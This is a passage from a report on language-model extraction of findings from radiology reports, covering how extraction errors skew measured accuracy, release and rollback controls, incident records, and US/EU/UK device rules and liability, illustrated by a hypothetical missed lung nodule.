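| Extraction with omissions only | 450 | 405 | 90% | 74% |
| Extraction with omissions and false entries | 640 | 407 | 64% | 75% |

When the language model omits a bleed that the image tool correctly detected, the detection looks like a false alarm and the tool's measured precision falls. If the model instead records a bleed that isn't there, the image tool appears to have missed it. Since most scans show no bleed, a 2% rate of these false entries is enough to cut the tool's measured sensitivity from 90% to 64%.

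People can correct most of these errors by reading the reports on which the two systems disagree. In the last row, there are 371 such reports, which would take about 12 hours to review, and only about seven errors would remain. Wiggins also recommends human review, to distinguish the image tool's mistakes from the radiologists'. However, if both systems tend to fail on the same patients, more errors will remain because reviewers won't read the reports on which the systems agree.

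The measured accuracy also depends on which model does the extraction. Flanders and colleagues measured the same image tool on the same 29,766 scans with four yardsticks:

| Yardstick | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| Three best models together | 53% | 62% |
| At least five of nine models agree | 50% | 71% |
| At least four of eight open models agree | 46% | 74% |

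A hospital that switched from the top row to the bottom row would see precision rise by 15 points, even though the image tool had not changed. Extraction errors may also explain part of the low sensitivity. The prompt specified "intracranial" bleeding but did not warn against counting scalp bruises, which the models often did.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is a more reliable reference standard than a single model. Their evidence is limited because they ranked the standards by how well each agreed with the image tool, and agreement doesn't show that a standard is correct. When people read 1,490 of the reports, the eight-model vote was correct on 65% and GPT-4o alone on 78%. However, this comparison is biased against the vote because most of the reports came from cases where the vote and the image tool disagreed.

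Extraction did much better in a study of Radiology Partners' scans. Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes a check of 200 head CTs that Aidoc's image tool had flagged for bleeding. The language model found a bleed in 120 of the reports, which would make the image tool's precision 60%. Reviewers found one more bleed that the model had missed in a report and, if the published percentages refer to all 200 scans, seven that the radiologists had missed. That would make 128 real bleeds and a precision of 64%, with most of the difference due to bleeds the radiologists missed. The sample can't show how many bleeds the image tool failed to flag.

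Yes-or-no questions also work poorly on vague reports. Flanders and colleagues excluded 236 of the 1,726 reports they reviewed because even radiologists couldn't tell whether the reports described a new bleed. ACR acknowledges that language models make mistakes and says it tests and monitors the ones it uses. Its registry also shows each hospital how it compares with others. Every hospital's figures contain extraction errors, so these comparisons are safer to rely on than the raw rates, but only if radiologists at different hospitals write in similar ways.

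### Changing the system on purpose

A hospital needs to know which AI tools it is running before it can control changes to them. ACR's practice parameter for imaging AI, a 2026 guideline that also covers tools that analyse text, recommends an inventory of every AI tool and its version. It also recommends that manufacturers notify customers before deploying a new version. For extraction, the hospital should pin the version, which means specifying an exact dated model instead of accepting the newest one. The model, prompt, schema and surrounding software then make up one numbered release. Every record should carry the release number so that staff can find everything a faulty release produced.

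Before any change to the system, staff run the new release on a regression test set, a fixed collection of reports with agreed answers. Suppose the set contains 300 critical findings, of which the old release finds 285 and the new one finds 287. That net gain of two could come from eight newly detected findings and six newly missed ones. Somebody should read the reports containing those six, because the missed findings may all be of one type, such as spine fractures.

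*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is about changes in how models behave, but two of its methods are also useful here. One is to test the same model twice, since any difference between the runs is noise. The other is to state how large a change the test could have missed. For example, if the new release finds all 285 findings that the old release found, it could still miss about 1% of such findings in ordinary use, by the rule of three.

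Running the system on the same test reports every night reveals changes that a cloud provider hasn't announced, but it can't detect a new report template because the test reports never change.

A new release that passes still needs validation on fresh reports of each type, then a short silent run alongside the old one. If the only change is a new template, the hospital can limit this work to reports that use it. The hospital should keep the old release available for a few months and decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, such as two omissions from the same new cause. After a rollback, the old release must reprocess every report the new one handled. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the hospital cannot roll back, and people have to take over the extraction.

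### When to switch it off

ACR recommends deciding in advance who may take an AI tool offline, although its specific examples of stop rules concern only children's scans. For extraction, it makes sense to stop when the nightly test fails, when more than 2% of signed reports don't reach the software, or when an audit finds several omissions with the same unexplained cause. A single missed critical finding is a poor trigger, because the system in the earlier example misses one a day and the hospital would never get to use it. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to apply the stop rules without waiting for a committee.

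If the system stops, staff can't take over all of its work, although they could read 100 head CT reports in a little over three hours. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which reports staff will read, and mark the rest "not processed" so that nobody takes an empty list to mean there were no findings. It should also tell radiologists at once that the system has stopped, because their phone calls are then the only protection for many patients. Occasional rehearsals are worthwhile, since a nurse who last compiled the fracture list by hand two years ago may not remember how.

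### What an incident record should hold

After a serious omission, the hospital has to find every other patient whose report was affected by the same fault. To do this, it needs both the text the radiologist signed and the text the model received. In Ireland, anyone who checked only the radiology department's copy would usually have seen nothing wrong.

In a hypothetical incident, a new chest CT template puts lung findings under a heading that the sectioning software doesn't recognise, so the software discards them.

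| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 12 May: a nurse notices that no chest CT patients have joined the nodule list since 8 May |
| Period affected | 8 May, 09:10, to 12 May, 15:40 |
| Text | Signed and received versions, with the missing passage marked |
| Release | Versions of the model, prompt, schema and interface |
| Output and review | Nodule "not mentioned"; no flags; no reviewer |
| Immediate action | Supervisor stops extraction from chest CT reports; staff read them by hand |
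| Extent | 412 reports, 31 with a nodule that needs follow-up |
| Patients | 22 already had follow-up arranged; the nurse reaches the other nine by 14 May |
| Cause and repair | Unrecognised heading; the software now holds any report that contains one |
| New test | A report in the new format, scored separately so that older results stay comparable |
| Outside notification | Whether the law requires a report to an authority, and who decided |

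The hospital should keep the same record even when a phone call or an alert doctor makes up for the omission and the patient is safe, because the fault will affect the next report in the same way.

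## Legal duties and accountability for a missed finding

An incident record can show how a finding was lost, but not who had a legal duty to prevent the loss or who should compensate the patient. This hypothetical case raises both questions.

A 61-year-old woman has a chest CT for a persistent cough. The radiologist describes a 9 mm nodule with irregular edges, calls it suspicious and recommends another CT in three months, but doesn't phone anyone. The hospital's extraction tool records the nodule as "not mentioned", so it never appears on the follow-up worklist. The doctor who ordered the scan skims the report for a cause of the cough and assumes that the nodule coordinator will arrange follow-up for anything else. Fourteen months later, the woman coughs up blood, and doctors find lung cancer that has spread.

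The hospital bought the tool from a vendor and rewrote part of the prompt. The contract requires a clinician to verify every output.

### Device status in the United States

If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer has to meet safety requirements and report serious incidents. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do, so the same language model could be part of a device in one product and not in another.

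In the US, a 2016 law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The entries for the three uses of extraction are interpretations of FDA's criteria and examples, not FDA rulings.

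| Criterion | Research database | Follow-up worklist | Urgent alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not process medical images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Makes no recommendation | Usually met | Doubtful |
| 4. Lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation | Makes no recommendation | Depends on the design | Not met if there is no time to check |
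| **Likely status** | Not a device | Exempt if well documented | Device |

Extraction software can easily meet the first two criteria, since FDA lists a radiology report as an example of medical information. Software that analysed the scan itself would fail.

The FDA gives no example of a research database. But a database that nobody uses to diagnose or treat patients probably falls outside the definition of a device, so it doesn't need the exemption. That would change if the hospital began using it to decide which patients to call back.

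The closest example to the worklist is software that analyses a patient's age, sex and radiology report for signs of weak bones, then gives a professional a list of follow-up options. FDA considers this software exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. The recommendations must go to a health professional, which FDA defines to include nurses and technologists but not patients, and clerks may not qualify either. A hospital that added automatic letters advising patients to have a scan could therefore turn an exempt worklist into a device.

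A worklist that gives only one recommendation, such as a CT in three months, may fail the third criterion because it is too specific. Since January, however, FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA made its January revisions without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

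Worklists are most likely to fail the fourth criterion. In another FDA example, software uses a radiologist's mammogram report to suggest follow-up options. Like the bone example, this one isn't urgent, and the two differ mainly in documentation. FDA treats the mammogram software as a device because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose what information the software uses, how it separated its development and validation data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

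Software that uses a language model may still qualify for the exemption. At a town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that such software may meet the fourth criterion if it gives professionals enough information to review its recommendations independently. For a worklist, that would probably mean quoting the sentence each entry is based on and publishing results for each type of report.

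But this safeguard would not have helped the woman, because the tool made no recommendation about her for the coordinator to review. FDA recognises that people may fail to act when software doesn't prompt them, and it recommends that software point out missing input data. But a worklist could include a perfect explanation for every entry and still omit one patient in 20. A hospital can adopt an exempt tool even though no regulator has seen its miss rate.

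Software that gives urgent alerts is more likely to be a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a professional, and software that uses the radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should move to a specialist centre. FDA says that not every alert is a device, and that this depends largely on whether the professional has time to consider the basis for the alert. An alert about a nodule that needs a scan within three months could be exempt, but one about a brain bleed probably couldn't.

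The same law separately exempts software that transfers, stores or converts the format of health professionals' findings, unless the manufacturer intends it to interpret or analyse them. Copying "9 mm" into a size field seems to qualify as conversion, but recording "cannot exclude" as "uncertain" seems to require interpretation. Software that selects which reports justify interrupting a doctor would also be hard to describe as a format converter, even if the vendor argues that its alert detects nothing and only forwards what the radiologist wrote.

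### European and British rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), search software can be a device if it uses language processing and contributes to a medical purpose, but not if it only performs simple record searches or parses data for non-medical purposes.

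A research database would therefore usually fall outside the rules, and a nodule worklist would probably fall within them. Intended purpose depends partly on promotional material, so a vendor that advertises that its worklist catches forgotten cancers would find it hard to argue that the list is a scheduling tool. The possible harm affects a device's risk class, but not whether the software is a device.

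Rule 11 of the regulation sets that class. According to the Johner Institute, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that issues alerts about brain bleeds would probably be in class IIb or III.

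The worklist's class is less clear. A literal reading of the rule might put it in class III, because a missed nodule can lead to an incurable cancer. The vendor could argue that the list only informs a decision to order a scan, which is rarely dangerous. An outside body must assess the manufacturer's product in any of these classes, but higher classes require more evidence. A hospital that builds its own tool may avoid most of these requirements under an exemption for devices made and used in the same institution. One condition of the exemption is that no equivalent product on the market meets the needs of the hospital's patients.

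The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It generally counts an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs outside assessment, as a class IIa worklist would. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these duties. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. The standalone category includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which might cover some urgent alerts. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reported in July that the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft.

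In Great Britain, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives that predate the current EU regulation. Whether software is covered again depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, but the older rules put more software in the lowest class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the same worklist could need outside assessment there but not in Great Britain.

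### The radiologist and the ordering doctor

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her harm. Several people or organisations can be liable for the same injury.

The radiologist in the woman's case reported the nodule and recommended the right next step, but a written report may not have been enough. Under the American College of Radiology's practice parameter on communication, radiologists should go beyond routine delivery for urgent findings and for findings that could seriously harm the patient over time if nobody acts. A suspicious nodule could well be in the second group. The college says its parameters don't set a legal standard of care, but a patient's lawyer can still ask an expert witness whether a careful radiologist would have followed this one.

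Courts have considered similar failures that did not involve AI. In *Stanley v. McCarver*, a nurse had a chest X-ray as part of a job application. The radiologist reported an abnormality, but nobody told her, and about ten months later she learned that she had lung cancer. In 2004 the Arizona Supreme Court held that the radiologist owed her a duty of reasonable care, even though they had no ordinary doctor–patient relationship. The court did not decide whether he had breached that duty.

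The doctor who ordered the woman's scan is in a weaker position than the radiologist because the report was available and its recommendation was clear. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2016 UK standards on communicating reports make the requesting doctor and clinical team responsible for reading reports and acting on them. Radiologists have to flag reports that need an alert, and hospitals have to provide systems that deliver them.

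The doctor's best defence is that the hospital encouraged reliance on the worklist. If the hospital told doctors in a memo that the coordinator would arrange follow-up for every nodule, leaving it to the coordinator was more reasonable, and the hospital bears more of the blame. The doctor has little excuse if the hospital described the list as only a backup. Hospitals should therefore tell doctors in writing whether the coordinator will arrange follow-up or the list is only a backup, and update the notice when that changes.

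### The hospital and its reviewers

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees at work. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys an unsuitable tool, skips local validation or gives reviewers too little time. In the US, many doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors, which can make a claim about the hospital's own negligence particularly important.

In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a British case that did not involve software, an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait four to five hours. A nurse would actually have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, and a bleed left him with permanent brain damage. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court found the hospital trust liable and held that its duty did not depend on whether the person giving the information had medical training. By analogy,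 a hospital may be responsible if its worklist misleads a doctor into thinking that a patient needs no follow-up. The analogy is imperfect because the doctor could have checked the report.

Reasonable care also depends on the cost of a precaution, which American courts sometimes compare with the likely harm from omitting it. In the earlier example of a hospital with 5,000 critical findings a year, using a second model to search unflagged reports gave staff another 30 reports to read each day. At two minutes each, reading them takes about 250 hours a year and costs $15,000 at an assumed $60 an hour.

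Even in the worst scenario considered there, the search would find 25 of the 250 findings omitted each year. If phone calls would have rescued 95% of those patients anyway, the search would still help one or two patients a year, at a staff cost of about $12,000 each. Compensation for one missed brain bleed could be far higher. A hospital that knew its miss rate and decided against the search would struggle to defend that decision.

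Nobody reviewed the woman's record because it was not flagged. Suppose a coder had spent 20 seconds on it and clicked "approve". The coder may have been careless, but the hospital's conduct looks worse if it set a pace of 180 records an hour. The hospital, as the employer, would normally pay the compensation whichever of them was at fault. Fault matters more for discipline, and a hospital that punishes the coder without changing the pace will probably have the same accident again.

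### Proving that the delay caused harm

The woman also has to show that an earlier scan would have made a difference. Courts disagree about what to do when prompt treatment would probably have failed anyway.

In *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and treatment began about nine months late. The patient's chance of long-term survival fell from 42% to 25%. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two. His chance had been below 50% even before the delay, so he couldn't show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him.

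In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a delay in diagnosing lung cancer reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. In 1983, the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim for that reduction to go ahead. Some other American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

Doctors can often cure a lung cancer as small as 9 mm, so the woman might succeed even under the English approach. The defendants would look for evidence that the cancer had already spread by the first scan.

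### Mock jurors

In the US, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor's use of AI was reasonable. Researchers have tested how people might decide, using invented lawsuits about radiologists who missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more harshly if AI had found the abnormality than if no AI had been involved. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

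AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less harsh on a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because a radiologist may reasonably dismiss an alert from a system that is usually wrong.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, had 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

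These studies concern images and invented cases, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence for longer. If the results carry over to extraction, an ordering doctor who misses a nodule may look less blameworthy when the tool missed it too, but a log showing that the doctor ignored an alert would be evidence against them. Clinicians in the emergency-department study described earlier ignored GPT-4o's output in most flagged visits. A hospital that sends doctors alerts they have no time to read may be increasing the doctors' legal risk without helping patients.

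The two-look result also needs careful interpretation, because a second reading helps the patient only if the reader might notice something new. A hospital could satisfy jurors by adding another "approve" button without raising its measured catch rate.

### The vendor and its contract

Software contracts commonly limit what a vendor has to pay its customer, and many make the customer responsible for checking results. In the woman's case, the vendor will point to the clause about clinicians verifying every output, which may protect it against a claim by the hospital. The woman never signed the contract, so the clause generally can't remove any rights she has against the vendor.

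The clause also conflicts with how the hospital uses the product. Verifying every output would require staff to read every report, which the hospital bought the tool to avoid. If the vendor sold the tool for selective automation, the hospital can argue that the vendor knew nobody would follow this condition. It would be better to settle this before signing. A useful contract would state the tested sensitivity for each type of report, require notice before any change to the model and specify who pays for harm from a defect.

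In the US, the woman could claim that the vendor was negligent or that it sold a defective product. Courts there have not agreed whether software counts as a product for this purpose.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they weren't negligent. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The law firm Wolf Theiss notes that products already on the market stay under the old rules, so a hospital's current extraction tool may not be covered.

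Suppose the woman lives in the EU and the tool came onto the market in 2027. She would have to prove that the tool was defective, which under the directive means that it didn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. A single omission might not meet this test. The vendor could argue that it disclosed a miss rate of 5% and that no extraction tool is perfect. She could reply that the radiologist plainly described the nodule and recommended a scan, and that the tool was meant to prevent missed follow-up but failed to do so. Courts have to consider such a failure when a product's purpose is to prevent harm.

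Other parts of the directive would help her. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows the defect or link is likely. The vendor may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

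The vendor's liability to the patient wouldn't be reduced if the ordering doctor was also careless, and a disclaimer in the vendor's contract with the hospital wouldn't protect it. The vendor could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to argue now that researchers have repeatedly documented omissions. It also couldn't avoid liability by blaming the defect on a later update that it controlled, which matters for cloud models that the provider changes after the sale.

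A hospital that builds an extractor around an open-weight model could also be a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. However, a product enters service under the directive only when someone first uses it in the course of a commercial activity. A private clinic would probably meet this condition, but it is less clear that a publicly funded hospital would.

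The woman's hospital changed a vendor's prompt instead of building its own tool. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then markets it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where no product-safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and also increases or changes the risk. Telling the model to ignore nodules under 10 mm might count as substantial, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt wouldn't. If the vendor let customers edit the prompt, it should have foreseen that they would make changes.

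These rules apply alongside national negligence law, so the woman could still sue the hospital for poor validation or supervision even if the hospital isn't a manufacturer.

### Naming an owner and keeping a log

A hospital can't settle these legal questions in advance, but it can decide who is responsible for what. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on this in September 2025. CHAI (2025) describes it as the first instalment of their work together. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is non-binding. A patient's lawyer could still use it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

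Under the guidance, hospitals should create formal teams to manage AI, according to HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025). They should also validate tools locally and monitor them continuously, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* explains. A committee is useful for setting policy, but it is a poor choice for daily responsibility because each member can assume that another is watching. For extraction, each type of report needs one named owner and a deputy. This is one workable division of responsibilities:

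| Responsibility | Owner | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each use, and decide whether it is a backup or the only channel | Medical director | Tells doctors whether they may rely on the worklist |
| Approve extraction from chest CT reports, and stop it if necessary | A named chest radiologist | Sets the minimum sensitivity for nodules |
| Control changes to the model, prompt and software | Head of clinical IT | Blocks the new prompt until it passes testing |
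| Check flagged records and audit unflagged ones | Review manager | Gives reviewers enough time and measures what they catch |
| Make sure patients on the list have their scans | Follow-up coordinator | Can act only if the nodule reaches the list |
| Read the report and act on it | Ordering doctor | Arranges the scan or confirms that someone else has |

The owner of a report type needs the authority to stop extraction from it and paid time for the work. Otherwise, the hospital is making the owner take the blame for failures they can't prevent.

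The second requirement is a log that links each step for every report, including the ones that seem to contain nothing of interest. Here is what it might hold for the woman:

| Item | Entry | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report | Suspicious 9 mm nodule; CT in three months | The radiologist reported it |
| Text the model received | Complete | The software did not lose the passage |
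| Release | Vendor's model, hospital's prompt version 7 | Which version to test |
| Output | "Not mentioned"; 4% probability of "present" | Whether a lower threshold would have caught it |
| Review | No flag; no reviewer | No individual reviewer approved the record |
| Delivery | Ordering doctor opened the report on 12 March | The doctor had access to the recommendation |

With this log, the hospital can rerun the same text with prompt version 6. If version 6 finds the nodule every time and version 7 never does, the hospital's own change is the likely cause. If both versions miss it, the next things to examine are the vendor's model and the hospital's decision to release it. The contract should guarantee access to old versions of the model so that the hospital can run this test.

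Ten years is a sensible minimum for EU hospitals to keep these logs. The AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the woman's cancer came to light after 14 months. Under the new product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and claims normally expire after ten years. Privacy law may require hospitals to restrict access to the logs or justify keeping the text for so long.

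### Telling the patient and reporting the incident

The hospital should tell the woman what happened before a lawyer does. In England, healthcare providers must by law tell patients about certain serious safety incidents and apologise. Rules elsewhere vary, but the ethical case is the same. A useful explanation would include the facts that the first report described the nodule, that software left it off a list and that nobody arranged the scan. "A technical issue affected your follow-up" would be true, but it would hide that two doctors had a chance to act.

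The hospital also has to contact other patients affected by the same fault, even if most have come to no harm. It shouldn't wait for lawyers to agree on who was to blame, because another patient may still have a curable cancer.

Reporting outside the hospital depends partly on the tool's legal status. American hospitals must report deaths related to a medical device to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. If the worklist is exempt software, those duties don't apply to it, so FDA may never learn of the woman's case. The joint guidance partly fills this gap, since its seven elements include voluntary reporting of AI safety events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. A voluntary system will miss many cases, particularly if hospitals fear lawsuits, but even a few reports of the same fault could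 warn the vendor's other customers.

### Who should bear the liability

Some argue that clinicians should remain liable for a missed finding because they are licensed professionals and can read the signed report. This argument is persuasive for the ordering doctor, whose duty to read the report predates extraction software, but much less so for a reviewer or coordinator who sees only what the tool has found. Making reviewers and coordinators liable for omissions would encourage them to read every report in full, and the hospital would then have little use for the tool.

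Others would put more liability on vendors. A vendor knows its product better than any customer does, sees failures across many hospitals, can fix a fault for all of them at once and can include the cost of compensation in its price. But it doesn't control whether a hospital changes its report template, ignores a warning or stops making phone calls. If vendors had to pay for every harmful omission regardless of how hospitals used their tools, they might lower their thresholds until staff had to check nearly every report. Some would probably stop selling backup tools that, on balance, help patients.

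The hospital is the best party to bear the main liability. It decides whether a list of extracted findings is a backup or the only channel, which reports the tool handles, how many people review them and what to tell doctors to expect. It can also insure itself, and a patient can identify it without having to work out which component failed. The strongest objection is that a small hospital can't inspect a vendor's model and may have little power to negotiate. The hospital should therefore be able to recover its costs from the vendor when the cause was a product defect, an unannounced change or a fault the vendor knew about but didn't disclose.

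In the woman's case, the hospital would compensate her first. If the log showed that the hospital's own prompt caused the omission, the hospital would bear most of the cost. If the vendor's model had failed in the same way at other hospitals and the vendor had said nothing, the vendor should pay most of it. The ordering doctor would have to answer for not acting on a clear recommendation, whatever the software did.
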